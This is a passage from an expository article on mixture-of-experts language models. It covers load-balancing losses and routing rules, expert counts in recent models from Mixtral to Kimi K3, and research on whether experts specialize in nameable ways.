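CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If four experts have importances of 70, 10, 10 and 10, the mean is 25 and the squared CV is 1.08. If all four have an importance of 25, the squared CV is zero.

Experts with equal importance can still do unequal amounts of work. One expert might receive 10 words with a weight of 0.9 each, and another 90 words with a weight of 0.1 each. Both have an importance of 9, but the expert with 90 words does nine times as much computation. The second term therefore penalizes the squared coefficient of variation of the load, which is the number of words each expert receives.

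A count of words changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it directly. Instead, the system uses the random noise in the gate's scores to compute, for each word and expert, the probability that the expert would make the top *k* if the gate drew new noise for that expert alone. For example, suppose the four experts from earlier have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, *k* = 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 but happens to be zero for every expert except C. Expert C, at 0.5, needs noise more than one standard deviation above average to beat B's score of 1. The probability of this is 0.16, so C counts as having received 0.16 of a word. A small increase in C's score raises that figure smoothly, so gradient descent can use it.

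Shazeer and colleagues tested the two terms on a layer of 256 experts, with ten passes through the smaller news collection:

| Weight on importance loss | Weight on load loss | Test perplexity | Busiest expert's load, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.8 | 17.80 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 35.6 | 1.47 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 35.7 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 35.7 | 1.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 1.07 |

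Without balancing, the 256-expert model did no better than a balanced model with 32 experts, which had a perplexity of 39.7, probably because most of the layer's capacity was wasted. The squared CV of the load was about 9, which by a standard formula (the number of experts divided by one plus the squared CV) is equivalent to an even load on about 25 experts.

Either loss alone recovered the lost quality. Raising the weight on both losses from 0.01 to 1.0 evened out the load further without changing perplexity, but the ablation didn't measure how specialized the experts were.

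### The loss that GShard and Switch share

GShard and the Switch Transformer replaced the two terms with one. Let $f_i$ be the fraction of tokens that the gate sends to expert *i*, with one expert per token. The fractions add up to one, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal. Lepikhin and colleagues start from this sum of squares. It is closely related to the 2017 load loss, because

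$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^2 = 1 + \text{CV}(f)^2$$

for *N* experts. The fractions come from counting, so they have no useful derivative either. Lepikhin and colleagues therefore replace one of the two factors in each square with $P_i$, the average softmax weight that the gate gives expert *i* over all the tokens in the batch. This average usually rises and falls with $f_i$, and it changes smoothly with the gate's weights. In the version that Fedus and colleagues use, the result is

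$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

Multiplying by *N* keeps the balancing loss under uniform routing the same for any number of experts. The constant α sets the strength of this loss. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with the main loss.

With four experts and uniform routing, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25, and the loss before multiplying by α is 4 × 4 × 0.0625 = 1. If the gate instead sends 70 percent of tokens to the first expert and 10 percent to each of the others, with average weights of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the products $f_i P_i$ sum to 0.385 + 3 × 0.015 = 0.43, and the loss before multiplying by α is 4 × 0.43 = 1.72. At α = 0.01, the imbalance adds only 0.0072 to the total loss.

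The slope of the loss matters more than its value. Training treats $f_i$ as a fixed number, so $f_i$ works like a price on using expert *i*. For a token with gate weights $p_i$, the slope with respect to the score of expert *i* is proportional to

$$p_i\Big(f_i - \sum_j f_j\,p_j\Big)$$

A token with the average weights above gives 0.55 × (0.7 − 0.43), or about 0.149, for the busy expert, so training lowers that expert's score. A token for which the gate is nearly certain, with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, gives only 0.017. The balancing loss therefore acts mostly on tokens about which the gate is undecided. The formula doesn't take into account how well an expert handles a token, so if the busy expert is by far the best for an undecided token, only the prediction loss can keep the token there.

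### Two objections to the formula

Fedus and colleagues write that uniform routing minimizes this loss. Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, object without proof that balanced routing is not its global minimum. An example with two experts shows that they are right. If three quarters of the tokens go to the first expert with a weight barely above 0.5, and the rest go to the second with a weight close to 1, the load fractions are 0.75 and 0.25, but the average weights are about 0.375 and 0.625. The loss is then about 2 × (0.28125 + 0.15625) = 0.875, which is lower than the value of 1 for an even split.

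This can happen because the formula multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average weight, and the expert with more tokens may have the lower average weight. But gradient descent wouldn't stay at this point, because the loss still penalizes weight on the first expert more heavily. Training therefore lowers that expert's score, and the tokens with weights barely above 0.5 soon switch to the second expert.

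Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, point out a different weakness. If the average weights are all equal, the loss is the same for every possible load. If a gate gave the first of four experts a tiny advantage on every token, that expert would receive all the tokens, yet the loss would still be almost exactly 1. They conclude that the loss fails to push toward balance in such a case, but training would still move weight away from the first expert, because the slopes with respect to the average weights would be 4 for that expert and 0 for the others (before multiplying by α). Both objections show that a low loss is poor evidence of balance, so a developer who wants to know the load should count tokens.

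### Balancing by selection rules

Several methods balance the load by changing how tokens and experts are matched, which reduces or removes the need for an extra loss.

One way to balance the load is to let each expert choose its tokens. With 1,024 tokens and 8 experts, each expert takes the 128 tokens with the highest scores for it, so the load is exactly equal. Hua and colleagues note two drawbacks. Some tokens may get several experts while others get none, and the method breaks the rule that a language model may use only earlier text. Whether an expert picks the tenth token depends on how the five-hundredth token scores, and when the model is writing, the five-hundredth token doesn't exist yet. Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives this as part of the reason top-k routing remained the standard for models that generate text.

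Lewis and colleagues treat the matching of tokens to experts as an optimization problem. Their BASE layers (short for balanced assignment of experts) give every expert the same number of tokens and, within that constraint, find the assignment with the highest total score. Suppose four tokens are split between experts A and B, and all four score higher with A, by margins of 4, 1, 3 and 0.5. Two of them have to go to B, and the total falls least if these are the second and the fourth, which have the smallest margins.

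The model multiplies the chosen expert's output by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the expert's score. If the expert helps with a token, training raises the score, so experts can specialize without a second expert for comparison. At test time the model no longer requires each expert to receive the same number of tokens. It sends each token to the highest-scoring expert, because balancing over a whole passage would leak information about later tokens. In training runs of about two and a half days on 128 processors, BASE layers roughly matched top-2 routing and reached a lower perplexity than the researchers' own version of Switch.

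Wang and Kantarcioglu describe a simpler rule that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in its V3 model. Each expert has a bias, a number that the gate adds to the expert's score when choosing the top *k*. After each training step, the system lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the gate chooses, not how it weights their outputs. If A scores 0.6 with a bias of −0.15 and B scores 0.5 with a bias of 0, a top-1 gate chooses B and gives its output a weight based on 0.5.

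The bias steers tokens away from overloaded experts and, like the assignment in BASE layers, first moves tokens whose gate scores for two experts are close. Unlike the auxiliary loss, it sends no balancing gradient to the gate's vectors. Some tokens still go to an expert other than the one the gate scored highest, so the method changes what each expert trains on even though it adds nothing to the gate's loss.

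### Routing by a fixed table

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, removed the learned gate. A fixed table, made before training, assigns every token in the vocabulary to one expert. If the table sends "bank" to expert 12, expert 12 processes every "bank", whether the text is about rivers or loans. The expert still receives the token's full vector, which includes information from the context, but the context doesn't affect which expert runs.

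They tried several tables in a model with one layer of 64 experts, trained on Reddit discussions. All the models in this table use about the same computation per token:

| How the layer chooses an expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Position of the token in the text | 25.07 |
| Similar tokens share an expert | 23.90 |
| Learned gate with balancing loss (Switch) | 23.65 |
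| Random table | 23.22 |
| Similar tokens spread over different experts | 23.17 |
| Random table, adjusted to even out the load | 23.16 |

Compared with the dense model, a random table lowered perplexity by 1.68 and the learned gate lowered it by 1.25. So, at least in this setting, most of the benefit of having experts doesn't require a meaningful division. Cho and Bengio made a similar guess in 2014, that a reasonable partition might work without training the gate for the task.

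The division can't be completely arbitrary, though. A token's position in the text is almost unrelated to the processing it requires, and routing by position gave no benefit. In the successful tables, each expert always receives the same tokens, so it can learn things specific to them. The table that assigned similar tokens to the same expert, which is the closest to a division by meaning, performed worst of those based on the token itself. Roller and colleagues had considered that similar tokens might need separate experts because distinguishing them takes more capacity. But spreading similar tokens across experts worked no better than the balanced random table, so there is little evidence for that idea. Grouping similar tokens may also have made the load less even.

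Learned routing did better than the fixed random table in one configuration, with 16 experts in each of five layers, where Switch reached a perplexity of 23.00 and the table 23.21. Making the balancing loss ten times stronger had improved Switch from 23.19 to 23.00. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning where to send tokens matters more when there are few experts. These are small models from 2021, and the results don't show that a random table would match a modern gate across dozens of layers.

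A fixed table passes the prediction test for a legible division perfectly, because anyone with the table knows which expert will process a token. But the vocabulary has 8,008 tokens, so each expert gets about 125 unrelated tokens on average, and no name covers them. Efficiency evidently doesn't require nameable experts, so any pressure toward them must come from something else. For example, tokens that benefit from the same computation might also be tokens that people would group together.

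### Counting the load over a larger batch

Every balancing method counts tokens over some set, and the choice of set can determine whether experts can specialize. Suppose there are four documents of equal length, on chemistry, law, cooking and football, and the router sends every token in each document to that subject's own expert, with all of its weight. Counted over the chemistry document alone, one expert has all the tokens and all the weight, and the balancing loss before α is 4, the highest possible value. Counted over the four documents together, each expert has a quarter of both, and the loss is 1. The routing is the same in both cases, but training would break up the specialists only in the first.

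Large models train on many processors, and each processor may hold only a few passages at a time. If each processor balances its own tokens, this tends to spread the tokens of those few passages across the experts. Lewis and colleagues noted in 2021 that the tokens on a processor usually come from the same kind of text, which they thought might make it difficult for experts to specialize by domain. Their system therefore sends every token to a random processor before computing the balanced assignment, so that each processor balances a mix of different kinds of text.

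Global-batch balancing has the same aim, and adds up the counts from all the processors before computing the loss. Li reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 128 experts per layer and 8 active per token, relies on it. In addition to its biases, DeepSeek-V3 includes a small term that works in the other direction, discouraging extreme imbalance within any single passage. The example of the four documents shows only that balance over varied text permits specialists, not that they will form or that they will divide the text by subject.

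### The case that balancing harms specialization

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, describe a second feedback loop, set off by the auxiliary loss. To even out the load, the gate sends some tokens to experts that don't suit them. Those experts then learn from the same kinds of tokens as other experts and become more alike. This makes the gate's weights more uniform, so more tokens go to unsuitable experts. Hua and colleagues make a related argument, illustrated with a simulation, that the loss pushes tokens toward the boundaries between experts, where a small change in the input can switch the choice of expert.

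Guo and colleagues tested a remedy on three pretrained models with about 16 billion parameters each. They kept the auxiliary loss and added two others, one that penalizes similarity between the outputs of experts that run on the same token and one that rewards gate weights that vary more from token to token. They fine-tuned each model separately for each of 11 benchmarks, with 6,000 examples per benchmark, by training small matrices added to the gates and experts. Overlap between experts fell by up to 45 percent, the variance of the gate weights more than doubled, and the load stayed as even as before. Scores improved on most of the benchmarks. On one set of school mathematics problems, the model that gained most over the auxiliary loss alone rose from 15.7 to 35.0 percent, and the model that gained least rose from 82.3 to 87.6 percent.

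In these results, overlap between the experts fell sharply while the load stayed just as even, so it is hard to blame balance itself for their similarity. Guo and colleagues themselves argue that balance and specialization are compatible. The setting is also unusual. Fine-tuning on mathematics alone resembles the single chemistry document, because an even load over uniform text forces every expert to take a share of the same subject. Guo and colleagues accept that balancing effectively prevents idle experts in large-scale pretraining, and they mainly criticize what happens afterwards.

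### Router vectors under the auxiliary loss

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, offer the most direct measurement from pretraining. They argue that when the gate sends a token to an expert, the prediction loss changes both the gate's vector for that expert and the expert's input weights along the direction of the token's vector. Over many tokens, both become a kind of record of the tokens the expert has processed, so the gate's score comes to indicate how strongly the expert will respond.

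The auxiliary loss interferes with this record. The loss depends on every expert's softmax weight, so each token changes every expert's vector in the gate, even if the expert never processed that token. Token vectors within a layer tend to share an average direction, so the gate's vectors all pick up a component along it and grow more alike.

To measure the effect, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on about 50 billion tokens. The models had the same starting weights and 64 experts per layer, 6 of which ran on each token, plus 2 that always ran. One used the auxiliary loss and the other used DeepSeek's biases. They then computed the average cosine similarity between the gate's vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

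| Expert layer | Auxiliary loss | Biases only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.13 |

On average, the vectors were nearly three times more similar under the auxiliary loss. But both models used some form of balancing, and the model with biases was better balanced. Its busiest experts received about 8 percent more tokens than the average, compared with 53 percent more under the auxiliary loss. The model with the more even load therefore had the more distinct vectors, the opposite of what one would expect if an even load itself made the vectors more similar. The auxiliary-loss model also had the router z-loss, so the balancing rule wasn't the only difference.

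It is also unclear how much the similarity between gate vectors matters. Adding the same component to every vector in the gate adds the same amount to every expert's score for a given token. If scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7, 6 and 5, the softmax weights are still 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A large shared component would therefore raise cosine similarity a great deal without changing the routing. The real effect may go beyond a shared component, but the similarity figures alone can't establish that. The difference in prediction was also slight, with training perplexities of 15.09 for the auxiliary loss and 15.01 for the biases.

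Ahrac and colleagues also found the link between gate and expert in OLMoE, an openly released model whose developers used the auxiliary loss. Higher gate scores went with stronger responses inside the experts. When the researchers removed the gate's direction from the input to the selected experts, one layer at a time, the model's loss rose more than when they removed comparable directions in 15 of 16 layers. The link therefore persists under the auxiliary loss, though the auxiliary loss may weaken it.

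### The case that specialization needs balance

Without load balancing, as in the 2017 ablation, some experts can receive nearly every token and become generalists, while others receive almost none and specialize in nothing. Lewis and colleagues accordingly write that experts need careful balancing so that they can specialize in different parts of the input. The experts in Guo and colleagues' models had already been trained under some balancing rule, so fine-tuning them without one could do far less damage than training without one from the start.

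*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) supports the view that the amount of balancing is not the main problem. Teng, Li and Wen argue that an expert can receive its full share of tokens and still handle them badly. Their method keeps the auxiliary loss but gives extra weight in training to the errors of whichever experts are doing worst. In a model with 10.3 billion parameters, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 0.6625 to 0.6767, and measures of how closely experts matched particular domains also rose. When the researchers forced tokens to go to middle-ranked experts, the resulting increase in loss was 4.3 percent smaller than in the standard model.

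Teng and colleagues also trained a version that used biases instead of the auxiliary loss, and it scored 0.6431, below the standard model. In Ahrac and colleagues' experiment, the biases had performed slightly better than the auxiliary loss. The two groups used different models, measures and bias settings, so it is still unclear which method predicts better, and even less clear which gives more specialized experts.

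Every balancing method requires the experts to receive roughly equal shares of the tokens, but subjects differ in size. Suppose a layer has eight experts and uses one per token, so that each receives 12.5 percent of the tokens, and that 40 percent of the text is computer code and 2 percent is chemistry. Code would need more than three experts. Chemistry could make up at most 16 percent of one expert's tokens, and the rest would have to come from other subjects, so "chemistry expert" would be a misleading name even if that expert handled every chemistry token in the data. Using more, smaller experts loosens the restriction. With 256 experts, each would receive about 0.4 percent of the tokens, and chemistry could fill five of them.

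## Expert layers in frontier models since 2023

Most large language models with published designs now use many small experts. Mixtral, released by the French company Mistral AI in December 2023, had 8 experts in each layer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896. Developers first used more and smaller experts to try to make them more specialized, and have continued largely because this gives better predictions for the same computation.

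### Mixtral's eight large experts

Mixtral has the same architecture as Mistral 7B, an earlier dense model from the same company, except that eight feed-forward networks replace the single one in every layer. Each expert is a full-sized feed-forward network that expands a vector of 4,096 numbers to 14,336 and compresses it back to 4,096. Jiang and colleagues compared Mixtral with Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta with more than five times as many active parameters. Mixtral scored 70.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Llama scored 69.9 percent. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Mixtral scored 28.4 percent and Llama 13.8 percent.

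The experts only partly explain Mixtral's performance. Mistral 7B, which has no experts, had already scored 62.5 percent on MMLU, compared with 44.4 percent for the Llama 2 model of similar size. The fairest measure of what the experts added is probably the increase from Mistral 7B's score to Mixtral's 70.6 percent, although Mixtral also had more active parameters and its training data contained more languages.

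Li points out that Mixtral used an existing kind of router. It mattered because it took a conventional design from pretraining to a chat model that other people could download and run.

### Splitting experts into smaller ones

A Mixtral gate can choose 28 pairs from its eight experts. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued in *DeepSeekMoE* that having so few experts limits how specialized each can become. They described two problems. With 8 or 16 experts, each expert receives tokens that need very different knowledge and must store all that knowledge together. Because tokens sent to different experts often need some of the same knowledge, several experts also learn it separately, which wastes parameters.

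Dai and colleagues' stated aim was "ultimate expert specialization", meaning that each expert should hold focused knowledge that doesn't overlap with that of the others. This is closer to the 1991 goal than to the Switch Transformer's, although they wanted specialization mainly because they expected it to make better use of the parameters.

The first change splits the experts. Take a layer with 16 experts, 2 of which run on each token:

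1. Divide the neurons of each expert into four equal groups, and make each group an expert of its own. The layer now has 64 experts, each a quarter of the original size.
2. Run 8 experts on each token instead of 2. The layer stores the same number of expert weights as before and does the same amount of expert arithmetic.

The number of possible selections rises from 120 to 4,426,165,368. The same split would take Mixtral from 28 selections to about 10.5 million.

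Splitting each expert into four pieces loses almost nothing, because the output of a feed-forward network is a sum over its neurons. If the gate always chose all four pieces of an old expert together, with equal weights, those pieces would compute the same function as the old expert, apart from a constant factor. But the gate can also choose one piece from each of eight old experts. The original layer had to run two experts in full even for a token that needed only a quarter of each.

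### Adding shared experts

The second change sets aside one or more experts that run on every token, whatever the gate chooses. Dai and colleagues hoped that these shared experts would learn the common knowledge, so that the other experts (the routed experts) wouldn't each need a copy. To keep the computation constant, the gate chooses correspondingly fewer routed experts. With $K_s$ shared experts, the new value of a token's residual stream is

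$$h = u + \sum_{i=1}^{K_s} E_i(u) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{chosen}} g_i\,E_i(u)$$

where *u* is the vector that enters the layer. The shared experts have no gate weight. In the example, one shared expert leaves 63 routed ones, of which 7 run, and the number of possible selections falls to about 553 million.

Dai and colleagues credit an earlier version of the shared expert to Rajbhandari and colleagues, who introduced it in 2022 for engineering reasons.

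### How much the two changes help

Dai and colleagues trained small models with nine layers on 100 billion tokens. All the sparse models in this table have about 2 billion parameters, except the GShard version with larger experts, which has about half as many expert weights again:

| Design | Experts that run on each token | Trillions of operations per 2,000 tokens | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
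| Dense | none | 2.9 | 2.060 |
| Fixed random table | 1 of 16 | 2.9 | 1.932 |
| Switch | 1 of 16 | 2.9 | 1.881 |
| GShard | 2 of 16 | 4.3 | 1.867 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 1 shared and 7 of 63, at quarter size | 4.3 | 1.808 |
| GShard, larger experts | 2 of 16, at 1.5 times the size | 5.8 | 1.808 |
| All experts always on | 16 of 16 | 24.6 | 1.806 |

With the same number of parameters and the same computation, DeepSeekMoE had a loss 0.059 lower than GShard's, more than four times the gain from running two experts instead of one. It nearly matched a model that ran all 16 full-sized experts on every token, which Dai and colleagues regard as the upper limit for a mixture of this size. They conclude that their design comes close to that limit, at least at this scale. The learned gate also beat the fixed table in this comparison, as it had for Roller and colleagues when they used 16 experts per layer.

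In separate comparisons, splitting each expert into two pieces improved overall performance, and splitting each into four improved it further. Adding one shared expert to GShard helped on most benchmarks. The number of shared experts hardly changed the loss, which was 1.808 with one, 1.806 with two and 1.811 with four.

These results show that smaller experts predict text better, but not that they are more specialized. To test specialization, Dai and colleagues blocked the experts that the gate ranked highest for each token and made it choose from the rest. DeepSeekMoE and the GShard model with larger experts both started with a loss of 1.808, but DeepSeekMoE's loss rose more. Its routed experts were therefore harder to replace, which is encouraging for containment. But the test blocked different experts for different tokens, so it doesn't show whether removing a particular expert would remove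 a particular ability.

They also switched off the shared expert and replaced it with an extra routed expert. The loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414, worse than the dense model, and they conclude that routed experts can't replace the shared one. That is true of the finished model, which had relied on its shared expert throughout training, but it doesn't follow that every model needs one. Li reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has no shared expert and leaves common abilities to form among the routed experts.

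### Published sizes, from Mixtral to Kimi K3

The figures for Kimi K3 come from Moonshot's report, *Kimi K3* (2026), and those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro from DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Li's survey covers the other models released after Mixtral. The expert counts exclude shared experts. V4-Pro has one shared expert per layer, and K3 has two.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Experts per layer | Used per token |
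|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 256 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% | 128 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | 128 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 384 | 6 |
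| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 896 | 16 |

The share of parameters used for each token fell steeply between Mixtral and Kimi K2 but has not fallen since. K3 uses a smaller fraction of its routed experts than K2 (1.8 percent, down from 2.1) but a larger fraction of its parameters, because the parts that always run have grown.

Moonshot released a successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training after pretraining, so its expert layers are presumably the same as K3's. Alibaba had previewed a model of similar size, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, in July, within days of K3's release, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

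A few designs also vary how much computation a token receives. In LongCat-Flash, a model with 560 billion parameters, the gate can choose some experts that return their input without doing any calculation. According to Li, the model uses between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, depending on the token.

### One token in a Kimi K3 layer

K3 has 93 layers, and all but one contain experts. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running the model efficiently, sets out what happens in an expert layer:

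1. The gate reads the token's vector of 7,168 numbers and computes a separate score between 0 and 1 for each of the 896 routed experts. It adds a bias to each score, as in DeepSeek's balancing method, and selects the 16 highest.
2. The gate rescales the 16 original scores, without the biases, so that they add up to one.
3. A matrix compresses the token's vector to 3,584 numbers, and all 16 experts receive this shorter version.
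4. Each expert computes 3,072 intermediate values and returns 3,584 numbers. The layer adds up these results using the gate's weights, and a second matrix expands the sum back to 7,168 numbers.
5. Two shared experts process the original, uncompressed vector, and the layer adds their outputs to the result.

All 896 routed experts use the same two matrices for compression and expansion. They cannot use any information that the first matrix discards, though the gate and the shared experts still can.

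In the first three expert layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed table picks the experts from the identity of the token, as in the hash layers that Roller and colleagues tested. This makes the routing in those layers perfectly predictable. DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary dense layers at this depth. Dai and colleagues had also kept the first layer of their 16-billion-parameter model dense, because the load on experts there took especially long to even out, and a fixed table may avoid that problem.

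### Why developers keep adding experts

Li gives separate justifications for splitting experts, which leaves the total number of parameters unchanged, and for adding experts, which raises it. Experiments by Dai and colleagues support splitting. For adding experts, Li cites the developers of Kimi K2, who reported that greater sparsity continued to improve results at a fixed number of active parameters. Shazeer and colleagues had also found this in 2017, with improvements up to 65,536 experts.

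Moonshot reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, meaning that the same computation produces a correspondingly better model. This figure combines the effects of more experts, new kinds of attention, new connections between layers and better training data, so it can't show how much the additional experts contributed. Li notes more generally that comparing scores from different models can't isolate the effect of an architecture, because the models also differ in data, length of training and much else.

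DeepSeek's two V4 models are a somewhat better comparison, because DeepSeek trained both in nearly the same way. V4-Pro has 5.6 times as many parameters as V4-Flash and uses 3.8 times as many per token. After pretraining alone, V4-Pro correctly answered 55.2 percent of the questions on a test of short factual answers, and V4-Flash 30.1 percent. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they scored 87.5 and 86.9 percent respectively. Fedus and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the Switch Transformer, where extra experts seemed to help most with facts. However, V4-Pro also uses more computation per token, which could account for some of the difference.

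### The cost in memory

All the experts still have to stay in memory. K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes with 16-bit weights, or about 1.4 terabytes with 4-bit weights, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). At 16 bits, the weights alone would fill 70 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. DeepSeek stores the routed experts of V4 in a 4-bit format and trains the model to tolerate the rounding.

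Small experts also make it harder to use processors efficiently. If a server handles 1,000 tokens at once and the load is even, each Mixtral expert receives 250 tokens, but each K3 expert receives about 18. With so few tokens per expert, processors spend too much of their time loading weights, the same problem as in 2017. Li warns that below some number of tokens per expert, reducing arithmetic no longer saves time. Dai and colleagues gave this as their reason for not splitting the experts of their 16-billion-parameter model any further.

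### The cost in communication

The DeepSeek report works out when a cluster can send tokens to experts on other processors, and return the results, without making the processors wait. Let *h* be the length of the vector and *d* the number of intermediate values in an expert. An expert has three matrices of *h* by *d* weights, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 6*hd* operations per token. Sending the vector at one byte per number and returning the result at two bytes takes 3*h* bytes. The ratio is

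$$\frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d$$

or 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro, whose experts have 3,072 intermediate values. If the processors can do no more than 6,144 operations in the time the network takes to move one byte, the transfers can finish while the processors are still calculating.

In this formula, the ratio depends only on the width of the expert, as in the similar calculation by Shazeer and colleagues in 2017. Splitting every expert into four would cut the ratio to 1,536, so the network would have to be four times as fast to keep up.

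DeepSeek overlaps the transfers with computation by dividing the experts into small groups. While the processors compute one group, the network delivers tokens for the next and returns results from the previous one. This made V4 run 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast in general use as on systems without this overlap. DualPipe, an earlier DeepSeek method for overlapping transfers with computation during training, required two copies of the model's parameters, as Wang and Kantarcioglu note. K3 reduces the amount of data sent by compressing the vectors, so sixteen copies of a vector contain 57,344 numbers instead of 114,688.

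### The cost in stability

DeepSeek's engineers also saw sudden jumps in the loss while training V4. They traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers and found that routing seemed to make these values worse. One remedy was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's weights, so the gate's choices no longer reacted immediately to each update. This slowed training by about 20 percent while it was active, so the system switched it on only after a jump. The other remedy was to cap the values inside each expert. Both worked, but the engineers say in their report that nobody fully understands why.

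### Closed models

Companies publish much less about their closed models. Google described Gemini 1.5 as a sparse mixture of experts in its 2024 report but didn't give the number or size of the experts. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from its 2023 report, and Anthropic didn't say in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 whether the model was sparse or dense. These documents don't describe the companies' current models. Li's August 2026 comparison of ten representative designs includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download, but none of the three companies' closed flagship models.

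The open models are close enough to the closed ones to be informative. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap looks larger in a ranking based on real users' sessions, in which K3.1 Pro came first among open models but 13th overall, according to 问舟. Outsiders couldn't apply the four tests for a legible division without access to the model itself, even if a company published its full design.

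### What changes for someone reading the model

When experts must share the work evenly, smaller experts can specialize more. A subject that makes up 2 percent of the text can account for at most 8 percent of any Mixtral expert's work, but it could account for all the work of about 18 of the 896 experts in a K3 layer, if training divides the work that way.

K3 also has far more experts to examine than Mixtral. Mixtral has 256 in total, few enough for a person to examine each one, while K3 has 82,432 routed experts. A token passes through 64 experts in Mixtral and 1,472 routed experts in K3, where a single layer allows about 7 × 10³³ different selections. The average gate weight of a chosen expert falls from one half in Mixtral to one sixteenth in K3. Switching off a single expert in K3 will therefore probably change little, even if that expert has a clear function, and a researcher may have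 to find and remove a whole group to see an effect.

A record of the gate's choices also covers less of the computation in newer models than in Mixtral. The published dimensions imply that routed experts hold about 11 billion of Mixtral's 13 billion active parameters, about 49 billion of K3's 104 billion, and about 24 billion of V4-Pro's 49 billion. The rest are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that run on every token. In the newest models, these parts hold about half of the active weights, and a routing log has no information about what they contribute.

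DeepSeek-V4 divides labor by subject only during training. After pretraining, DeepSeek trains a separate copy of the model for each of several areas, such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and calls these copies experts too. Each is a complete model that a person could name, test and use separately. DeepSeek then trains one final model to match the predictions of all of them on text that the final model generates. This procedure doesn't assign what the mathematics model learned to particular experts inside the final model.

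## What the experts of trained language models specialize in

The way developers train modern experts supports two opposite predictions about the experts' roles. The first is that people won't be able to make sense of them. Training rewards accurate prediction and an even load, not a division of work that people can name. Roller and colleagues even got good predictions when a random table assigned tokens to experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, conclude that without an explicit objective there is no reason to expect a gate to group tokens as a person would.

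According to the second view, specialization will appear even if no one designs for it, because it lowers prediction error. Shazeer and colleagues call the feedback between the gate and its specializing experts a "virtuous cycle". Java code and French prose continue in very different ways, so a division that helps prediction may well match categories people already have names for. Herbst and colleagues take this view and describe today's mixtures as inherently interpretable at the expert level.

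Both predictions could be partly right, because experts can differ in ways that help the model predict text but are hard to describe. Researchers have tested the predictions by examining which tokens each expert receives (routing specialization) and what it does with them (functional specialization).

### Which tokens an expert receives

Shazeer and colleagues examined a layer of 2,048 experts in a model that translated English into French. For three of these experts, they listed the inputs from a training batch that had the highest gate weights, along with the neighboring words. Expert 381 received words about research and innovation, and expert 2004 received words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "quick". Expert 752 received the word "a" where it introduces the object of a verb phrase about importance or leadership, as in "plays a central" and "taken a leading".

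Expert 752's role is much narrower than a subject such as politics, and it depends on both the word and its context. But three experts out of 2,048 are a tiny sample, and the lists include only the inputs with the highest weights. Expert 2004's list already contains "static" and "recurrent", which have little to do with speed, and inputs with lower weights could be even more varied.

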